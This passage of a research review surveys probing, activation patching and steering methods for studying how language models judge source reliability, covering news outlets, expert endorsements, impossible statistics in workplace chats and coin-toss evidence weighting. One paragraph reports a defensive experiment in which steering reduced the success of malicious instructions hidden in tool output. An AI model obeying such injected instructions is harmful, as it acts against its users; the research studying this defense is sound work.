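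The continuous probe gave a more useful result. When Liao and Cao left out one outlet at a time and predicted its score from the rest, R² peaked at 0.79 at layer 19. Layout alone could have produced part of this, since predicting each outlet's average score from the other three outlets with the same layout would give an R² of about 0.5. The probe evidently also picked up something beyond layout that generalises to new outlets, but it was still trained to predict the model's answer.

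If a probe still works on sources left out of its training, it does more than recognise names, and if it works on whole subjects left out of its training, it doesn't depend on the vocabulary of one topic. The evidence is stronger still if theory predicts where the probe should fail. Balcells and colleagues found that a probe trained on one process worked well on similar processes and poorly on dissimilar ones, roughly as the ideal beliefs implied. None of these tests shows that the model uses the information.

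### Patching

Activation patching tests whether it does. The experimenter copies one layer's activations from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt and calculates the *transfer*:

transfer = (recipient's score after patching − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

Suppose the donor is a *Daily Mail* page with a score of +1.5 and the recipient is a *National Enquirer* page with a score of −4.5, a difference of 6. If patching raises the recipient's score to −2.3, the score has risen by 2.2, so the transfer is 2.2/6, or about 0.37. A transfer of 0 means the copied activations made no difference to the score, and a transfer of 1 means the recipient now gets the donor's score.

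Liao and Cao averaged the transfers for this pair of outlets over six articles. The table applies those averages to the rounded scores in the example.

| Layer | Transfer | *Enquirer* score after patching |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 | −4.3 |
| 18 | 0.05 | −4.2 |
| 19 | 0.37 | −2.3 |
| 20 | 0.54 | −1.3 |
| 21 | 0.85 | +0.6 |
| 24 | 0.90 | +0.9 |
| 28 | 1.00 | +1.5 |

Both outlets use the tabloid layout, so layout can't explain the effect. A simple probe perfectly separated the two groups of outlets at layer 1, but copying the last token's activations at that layer did not change the answer. Information can therefore be present at a token long before the model uses it there.

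The rest of the pattern is harder to interpret. The transfer has to reach 1 at the last layer, because the answer at that point depends only on the last token's activations. The start of the rise, around layer 19, is more informative, but it shows only the layer at which the verdict reaches the last token. The model could have worked out the outlet's credibility several layers earlier, at the masthead's tokens, and passed it on later. Patching those tokens as well would test this. If the model assesses the outlet there, the transfer from those tokens should be high in the earlier layers and fall once the last token has the information.

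The same caution applies to *Layer of Truth*, in which Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained models on false claims and then replaced their activations at the last token of the prompt with those from the original model. This reversed up to 56.8% of the changed answers, and they found that the effects of the false claims were concentrated in late layers. But patching at the last token favours late layers regardless of where in the model the change began.

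Another result from Liao and Cao suggests that the layers they studied hold a general verdict rather than a representation of the source's reliability. They repeated the patching with two pages that had the same masthead but differed in article quality. Averaged over layers 19 to 21, the transfer was 0.75, almost the same as the 0.76 for pages that differed only in the masthead. If the patched state represented the source's reliability, it should have transferred the masthead's effect much better than the article's.

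### Steering

Patching copies everything at a token. Steering changes one direction and leaves the rest alone:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Liao and Cao found their direction with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once (in theirs, 32 of 28,672). They selected features that correlated with the credibility score, including one with a correlation of −0.84, and steered with the negative direction. It isn't surprising that steering with a feature chosen for its correlation with the answer changes the answer. With so many features and so few outlets, some strong correlations would also arise by chance.

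They applied it to articles in two versions that reported the same facts. The well-sourced version cited named people and public records, and the poorly sourced one relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. These were the average credibility scores before steering:

| | Well sourced | Poorly sourced |
|---|---|---|
| Four reputable outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Four other outlets | −1.00 | −4.21 |

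The outlet had about 1.8 times as much effect as the article's quality, which Liao and Cao describe as the source overriding the content. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because they asked whether the *source* was credible, and one weak article is limited evidence about the *New York Times*.

Steering lowered the reputable outlets' score on poorly sourced articles from +1.58 to −0.76. This narrowed the gap between the reputable outlets and the others by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. Liao and Cao call the effect selective because the other outlets stayed at −4.21. But they steered only the reputable outlets' pages, so the others' score couldn't have changed. Any direction that made the model more likely to output "No" would also have narrowed the gap.

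The model kept 75% of its response to article quality, so the steering hadn't simply broken it. The same direction also lowered the scores of other reputable outlets, such as NPR and Al Jazeera, at 61% of the original rate, so it is not tied to the eight names used to choose it. To test whether the direction concerns outlets at all, the experimenter should steer the model on every page and compare the result with that of steering along a random direction of the same length.

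The 41% also does not measure how important the direction is. Prompting the model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the gap by 89%.

#### Directions that don't come from the answer

*Who Endorsed It?* finds a direction from writing style instead of the model's answers. The researchers used correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a schoolchild, with no mention of who wrote them, and took the difference between the average activations for the two styles. They built similar directions for medicine and law. Subtracting the direction made models less likely to accept a wrong answer endorsed by a board-certified physician. This is better evidence of a state linked to expertise, because the direction came from writing style but affected the response to a job title.

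The models may have lost their trust in experts, or they may have become less responsive to hints of any kind. Steering them while they are given correct endorsements, and endorsements from first-year students, would help to distinguish the two.

A direction may not explain a model's usual decisions, even if it was built from sensible examples and steering along it has a strong effect. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an expertise direction from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. They then asked models whether to hire candidates for an IT job. Steering Llama-3-8B against the direction cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%. But without steering, the candidates it rejected often scored higher on that direction than those it accepted.

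A successful direction may not be unique either. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) learned directions that make six models more or less willing to rely on a user's unverifiable claims, training one set on the user's message and another on the model's reply. The two sets affected behaviour similarly but were quite different, so neither can be the unique representation of trust.

### What a test of domain-limited reliability needs

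No published study appears to have used this procedure on sources that are reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. A few have used parts of it.

Fuentes and Mueller came closest with another experiment. They followed questions from 20 professions with a sentence giving the user's job, which was either relevant or irrelevant. For nearly every profession, the activations scored higher on the expertise direction when the job fitted the question. The direction came from sentences that named no subject, so this is some evidence of a general state that responds to expertise in the subject at hand. However, the experiment concerned people asking questions, not sources making claims. The score could also reflect how well the job's name fits the question's vocabulary, and a job title doesn't show how often someone has been right.

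Lasnier and colleagues changed a model's trust in one source without changing its trust in another. Steering Qwen3.5-27B to lower trust at both the user's messages and the output of tools, such as a list of bank transactions, cut the success rate of malicious instructions hidden in that output from 33.6% to 7.1%. Steering only at the user's messages gave no such protection, because it left the model's trust in the tools unchanged. The separation came from where the researchers applied the steering, not from anything the model had learned about each source. They leave steering tailored to individual sources to future work.

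#### The probe

A full test could start from the crossed design, with two invented sources, one better on rivers and the other on medicine. The experimenter should swap their names between prompts so that each name goes with each track record equally often. The experimenter should then train a probe to predict the ideal observer's estimate of the source's reliability on the current subject, using activations from before the claim appears.

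In this design, a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined source and subject. Suppose the activations carry only the identity of the source and the subject, as separate signals. A linear probe can then only add a value for the source to a value for the subject. The total for "A on rivers" and "B on medicine" must equal the total for "A on medicine" and "B on rivers", because both contain the same four values. The probe therefore can't rate the first two combinations high and the other two low. A nonlinear probe could combine source and subject itself, so its success would be much weaker evidence that the model had.

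The probe should also work on new names, new pairs of subjects and new forms of evidence. A probe trained on lists of correct and incorrect forecasts should still work when the prompt gives a percentage instead. Otherwise, it may only be detecting how often the word "correct" appears near "river". For the random control, the experimenter can shuffle the labels between prompts, as Balcells and colleagues did with their ideal beliefs. Their probes failed almost completely on the shuffled labels.

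#### The intervention

The next step is to raise the model's internal representation of A's reliability on medicine and see what else changes. The table shows how the model's credence in endorsed claims should change, depending on what the experimenter actually altered.

| What the intervention alters | A on medicine | A on rivers | B on medicine | Medicine, no source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's reliability on medicine | rises | same | same | same |
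| Trust in A on everything | rises | rises | same | same |
| Plausibility of medical claims | rises | same | rises | rises |
| Tendency to say "yes" | rises | rises | rises | rises |

Only the first row would show that the model has a separate state for A's reliability on medicine. A further check is to have A *deny* a medical claim. The model's credence in that claim should fall if the intervention makes the model treat A as more reliable, but rise if it only makes the model more likely to say "yes".

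The experimenter must intervene where the change could affect answers about both subjects. If the intervention changes only the prompts about medicine, the answers about rivers will stay the same automatically, like the scores of the outlets that Liao and Cao didn't steer. One way to avoid this is to put both records and both of A's new claims in a single prompt, intervene once before the claims appear, and then ask about each claim. Changing only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction would link the two halves of the test. Balcells and colleagues intervened this way. When they replaced the belief their probe had found with an unrelated one, the models' predictions became much worse.

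The model's answers should first pass the crossed test, because failing to find a representation of reliability in a model that ignores the records would mean little. Researchers also need access to the model's activations. In Guan's river village scenario, Qwen3.5-27B responded strongly to the forecasters' records and Llama-3.3-70B only weakly, so Qwen would be the better starting point. Guan's prompts would need a second record for each forecaster, on a subject where the less accurate forecaster in the original prompts does better.

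## When a model's answers and its internal states disagree

A thorough test of source reliability measures a model in several ways: what it says about a source, how far it follows the source's claims, what a probe can read from its activations, and what happens when an experimenter changes those activations. These measurements often disagree. For example, models that rated a news outlet before answering followed their ratings only partly, and a probe couldn't detect which tag had defined an alias even though the tag had affected what the model learned.

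A disagreement may mean that the model has information it doesn't use. It may also mean that one measurement missed something, or that the two tested different things. Pradhan and Goley measured two of their models in all four ways, so the workplace chats in their study are a good case for deciding between these explanations.

### Impossible statistics in a group chat

In each chat, a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party give figures for the same quantity. It is either the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign or the share of a county's residents who have a disease. The researchers varied how the analyst supported the figure. For the customer question, the main versions were:

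- *A bare claim.* The analyst's model gives 75%.
- *A method.* The analyst adds that the model used 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts.
- *A method and valid statistics.* The analyst also gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true figure, of 72% to 78%.
- *A method and impossible statistics.* The interval is 74.97% to 75.03%.

With 2,400 customers, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the impossible one would take about eight million customers.

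The marketing version had a p-value of 0.00003 (the probability of getting such a strong result by chance) from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The disease version had a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

The researchers first showed six models only the analyst's claim, told them to act as statistical reviewers and asked them to identify any problems. Another model judged whether each review named the specific flaw.

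| Question | Flaw | Reviews that named it, from the worst model to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Interval too narrow | 95–100% |
| Disease | Correlation too high | 20–97% |
| Marketing | p-value too low | 0–23% |

The models then read the full chat and estimated the quantity. When the analyst disagreed with all three of the others, adding valid statistics to the method increased the analyst's influence on the estimate. On average, adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. Impossible statistics should not have increased it at all, and a careful reader might have trusted the analyst less because of them.

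Five of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. These models questioned the impossible interval in 12 to 29% of cases and the other two flaws in at most about 6%. Even when they questioned the numbers, they usually still endorsed the analyst, though the rate ranged from 32 to 96% depending on the model and the question. In one chat, the analyst said 49% while the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still estimated 52 to 55%, more than four-fifths of the way from the others' average to the analyst's figure.

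These rates are approximate. In a sample of 100 reasoning texts, a human found 24 that questioned the statistics. The classifying model flagged only 13 of those, plus 8 that the human did not.

### Whether the models ignored what they knew

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they weigh several sources. Some of their results support this conclusion much better than others.

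The marketing results barely support this claim. The models rarely spotted the impossible p-value even when they were looking for problems, so they trusted it in the chat mostly because they didn't recognise the flaw. The 74% average includes both these cases and ones where the models could recognise the flaw.

The results change when the questions are separated. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate. If all four counted equally, that share would be 25%.

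| Model and question | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, customers | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, customers | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, customers | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, disease | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, disease | 76% | 84% | 88% |

On the customer question, where every model could recognise the flaw, these three gave the analyst almost no extra credit for the impossible interval. The other three gave the impossible interval 53 to 64% of the credit they gave the valid one. These shares combine chats with different levels of agreement, so they are a rougher measure than the one that produced the 74% figure. But the models followed a similar pattern when asked which source was most credible. Opus chose a lone analyst in 94% of chats when the analyst gave only a method, in 98% with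 the valid interval and in 52% with the impossible one.

The disease question provides the best evidence of a real gap. Opus named the flaw in 96% of its reviews and Sonnet in 97%, yet the impossible correlation gave the analyst more influence in the chat than the valid one did.

Even this comparison has a weakness, because the reviewer had to find problems while the model in the chat had to give a number. All six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so naming a flaw among several other concerns doesn't show that a model treated it as serious. A better experiment would add a review within the chat and an estimate based on the analyst's claim alone, to separate the effect of the other sources from the effect of the question.

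#### Prompts that ask the model to check

The researchers tried three additions to the chat's instructions. Telling models to think critically about all the sources had little effect. Telling them to verify that the statistics were consistent reduced trust in impossible statistics, but often in valid ones too. The third addition was a checklist of the kinds of error to look for, such as an interval too narrow for its sample. The checklist was deliberately unrealistic, since users seldom know which error to expect.

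The table shows the weight of a lone analyst's figure before and after adding the checklist, averaged over the three questions. A weight of 0 corresponds to the average of the others' figures, and 1 corresponds to the analyst's figure.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
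| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

The checklist increased the difference in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28. This shows that the models can make some use of their statistical knowledge in a chat when the instructions tell them what to check. Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted impossible statistics clearly less also trusted valid ones less, but that is too harsh given the increased difference. The checklist was still a poor remedy, since it made Qwen and OLMo trust impossible statistics more.

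### What the probes missed

The researchers also probed Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 at the last token of the prompt. They trained each probe on one question, such as customers, and tested it on another, such as disease. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Qwen | OLMo |
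|---|---|---|
| Suitable and unsuitable methods, in the chat | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, in the chat | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, claim alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |

An unsuitable method used real technical terms that didn't fit the task. The probe for methods still had an AUC of 0.79 in OLMo after the researchers removed the direction that tracked prompt length, so it wasn't just measuring length. It also remained predictive after a similar control for the amount of jargon.

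Pradhan and Goley interpret the other two rows as a signal of validity that the chat suppresses. But the 0.87 and 0.88 overstate how well the probes transferred when the model saw the claim alone. A probe trained on the disease question ranked the customer and marketing claims exactly backwards, for an AUC of 0, but the researchers counted this as 1 because the probe still separated the two classes perfectly. Without this adjustment, the averages are only about 0.40 and 0.46. The activations did separate valid from impossible statistics, but the direction that indicated "impossible" on one question could indicate "valid" on another.

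Probes transferred well between the customers and marketing claims when the claim was presented alone (AUCs of 0.78 to 1.00), but poorly in the chat (0.50 to 0.64). The impossible versions of both claims contain a p-value with many zeros, so the probes that transferred well may have been responding to how the number looked.

The failure in the chat was also only a failure to transfer, because a probe trained and tested on customer chats distinguished valid from impossible intervals in OLMo with an AUC of 0.995. The information had therefore reached the last token in a form specific to that question. A nonlinear probe also failed to transfer, which makes a hidden general signal at that token less likely but does not rule it out.

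Even if every probe at the last token had failed, the model could still have drawn on the analyst's message while reasoning. Qwen and OLMo both questioned the impossible interval in some of their reasoning, so the information was evidently available to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying a model's internal workings, notes that low probe accuracy can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe isn't expressive enough to find it.

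#### Tracing the effect of the analyst's message

To test whether the analyst's supporting details affected the estimate, the researchers used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the details, which changed the estimate, and then restored the original activations at some tokens in one layer. They calculated the *recovery* from the first digit of the model's estimate, in the same way as the transfer in patching, with the noisy run as the recipient and the original run as the donor. If that digit is 7 originally, 5 on average with noise, and 6.5 after the activations are restored, the recovery is 0.75.

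In Qwen's lower layers, restoring the tokens of the supporting details recovered much of the estimate. Around layers 46 to 52 of 64, the final token became more important. The recovery curves were nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. A separate analysis of each network part's contribution to the answer found none that counteracted the impossible statistics.

This is good evidence that the supporting details affect the estimate, and by a similar route whether or not the statistics are possible. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do with time to think, because the researchers started the answer for it and made it give a digit immediately. Recovery is measured as a fraction of the total effect, so two curves can match even when one effect is much larger than the other.

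The details mattered much less when other sources agreed with the analyst. The researchers describe this agreement as closing a gate, but the effect may not need a special mechanism. If most of the other sources already give a similar figure, better support for the analyst can make little difference.

### Two beliefs with the same answer

Matching answers can also mislead, because they can reflect different beliefs. Suppose one forecaster has been right 9 times out of 10 and another 84 times out of 100. With a uniform prior, an ideal observer expects each to be right about 83% of the time. If both then make ten wrong forecasts in a row, the observer's estimate should fall to 45% for the first but only to 76% for the second. A test that measured only the initial estimates would miss this difference.

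Li and colleagues measured this difference in beliefs about coin tosses. They define the *weight* of a belief as the number of new observations it is worth:

w = m × a / S

- m is the number of new tosses the model sees.
- a is how much the old evidence still affects the estimate after the new tosses, as a fraction of the difference in the old evidence.
- S is how much the new tosses affect the estimate, as a fraction of the difference in the new tosses.

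Suppose a model sees 16 new tosses, so m = 16. Changing the old evidence from 25% to 75% heads, a difference of 50 percentage points, raises the final estimate by 40 points, so a = 40/50 = 0.8. Making the same change to the new tosses raises the final estimate by 10 points, so S = 10/50 = 0.2. The weight is 16 × 0.8/0.2 = 64, which means the model gives the old evidence as much weight as 64 new tosses.

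For an ideal observer with a uniform prior, a is n/(n + m + 2) and S is m/(n + m + 2), so the weight w given to n old tosses is exactly n. Taking a ratio also corrects for a model that states every probability too cautiously. For example, a weight of 64 stays at 64 if both a and S are halved.

#### Records and summaries

The researchers asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss, which should give the same answer. They asked both questions with the full record of 64 tosses and with the one-line summary of its counts. Each number in the table should be 64.

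| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weight depended on the form of the evidence and the wording of the question. Larger open models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. If the experimenter asked only about the next 100 tosses, Qwen3-32B's belief would seem five times as firm when based on a summary as when based on a record.

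Reasoning largely solved the problem. Three Qwen models that could reason before answering gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted a record, its answer nearly always followed the mistaken count.

Some newer proprietary models also did well. Gemini 4 Argon gave records and summaries weights of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both about 66, though its reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave records weights of 67 to 72 but summaries only 39 to 49. These results come only from coin tosses. The method should carry over to source reliability, because a forecaster's list of correct and incorrect forecasts has the same structure as a list of coin tosses.

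#### A source's report

In another version, a source reported the coin's probability of heads, and the prompt stated that the source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. Suppose the source reports 75% and an inaccurate report carries no information. An ideal observer would first estimate 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 50%, or 74%, for the 95% source and 64% for the 55% source. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the observer should discard the report from either source and estimate about 28%.

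Of the six models that Li and colleagues ran locally, only Qwen3-32B both relied less on the worse source at the start and moved away from that source's report when the tosses contradicted it. After 16 tosses, a report from the better source, which was 95% reliable, still had 83% of its original effect, while one from the worse source, which was 55% reliable, had 45%. But the model initially discounted the worse source much too little. That source's report moved the model's estimate by 0.82 points for each point reported, when the ideal is 0.55.

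Llama-3.1-8B never revised the report when asked about the next 100 tosses, but gave the same report a weight of 54 tosses when asked about only the next one. Qwen3-8B gave the report a weight of 288 tosses on the first question and 10 on the second. An experimenter who asked only one of these questions could conclude that a model relies heavily on a source or that it readily discounts it, depending on the question.

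Llama's stated estimates and next-word probabilities disagreed here too. The source's report moved the stated estimate by 0.99 points for each point reported, but moved the probability of "H" as the next outcome by only 0.01. A record of 64 tosses moved the stated estimate by only 0.02, but moved the next-word probability by 0.74.

#### Steered beliefs

Steering can produce the right answer without the firmness that should go with it. Li and colleagues took the average difference in activations between coin-toss records with 75% heads and those with 25%, and added it once near the end of a 16-toss record. In the two smallest models, this typically changed the next-word probabilities about as much as changing the record itself did.

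Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the change in two models. At most 12% of it remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the difference between real records. An equally long neutral passage about a town library left the steered belief in place, so the new evidence had removed it. In Qwen3.8-27B, 34 to 61% of the steered change remained, more than the 29% for a real record.

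A change that makes a model rely on a forecaster might therefore disappear after her next few forecasts. The steering experiments on news outlets measured only the immediate answer, so they can't show whether the change would last.

The researchers found no internal state that carried the weight. In Llama, a record of 64 tosses had a weight of 17, measured from next-word probabilities. Adding the difference in activations between long and short records to a short record left its weight at 3 to 5. Copying the activations from the end of a long record into a short one didn't raise its weight either. But when the researchers blocked Llama from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses, the record kept only 29% of its weight.

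One proposal is that the models reread the evidence whenever they answer instead of keeping a running count. If they treat forecasters' records the same way, a probe at the last token might not detect how much evidence supports a source's reliability, even though the model can recover some of that information from the text. The activation tests covered only a few models, so a count could still be stored somewhere that wasn't tested.

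### Deciding what a disagreement means

When a model rates a source correctly but doesn't follow it, the experimenter should first check that both questions give the model the same reason to examine the source. In the tests with reviews and chats, the two questions did not give it the same reason.

Models often contain information that a probe can read but they don't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), models had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When a model chose wrongly, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time.

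An experimenter can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's answers change. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces this test to work by Elazar and colleagues.

This result should be interpreted cautiously, because a probe's direction can mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the two in a probe for true and false statements. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed up to 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%.

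*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. The parts of the image containing the objects affected the model's count in the middle layers, even though a probe could barely read the count from them there. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from them easily, but they no longer affected the answer. An experimenter who probed only the final layers would have picked the wrong place to intervene.

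| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| **Rated but not used.** The model rates the source correctly, but its answers don't reflect the rating. | The rating question prompts a check that the model doesn't otherwise make. | Ask for the rating and the answer in separate runs with the same evidence, then ask for the rating just before the answer. |
| | The effect is too small to change a choice. | Measure credence in log-odds. |
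| | The model relies on what it already knows. | Use claims about invented subjects. |
| **Decodable but not used.** A probe finds the source's reliability, but the answers don't depend on it. | The probe reads names, wording or the look of the numbers. | Test it on new sources, subjects and forms of evidence, and on random labels. |
| | The information is left over from an earlier step. | Remove the probe's direction and compare the effect with removing a random one. |
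| | The model uses it only for other questions. | Repeat the removal while asking for a rating or a choice of whom to consult. |
| **Used but not found by the probe.** Reliability changes the answers, but the probe fails. | The information is at another token or layer. | Patch each group of tokens at each layer, then probe where patching changes the answer. |
| | Its form differs between subjects or is nonlinear. | Train and test a probe within one subject, then try a nonlinear probe. |
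| | The model works it out while reasoning. | Probe during the reasoning, and compare answers with reasoning on and off. |
| **Same answer, different firmness.** Credences match now but change by different amounts later. | The beliefs rest on different amounts of evidence. | Add the same new successes and failures to both, calculate w, and see whether it grows with the length of the record. |
| | The model treats records, summaries and stated percentages differently. | Give the same counts in each form, with and without reasoning. |
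| | The wording of the question sets the weight. | Repeat with a second question that should have the same answer. |
| | Steering changed the answer without adding evidence. | Compare how much of the steered and natural beliefs remains after new evidence and after a neutral passage. |
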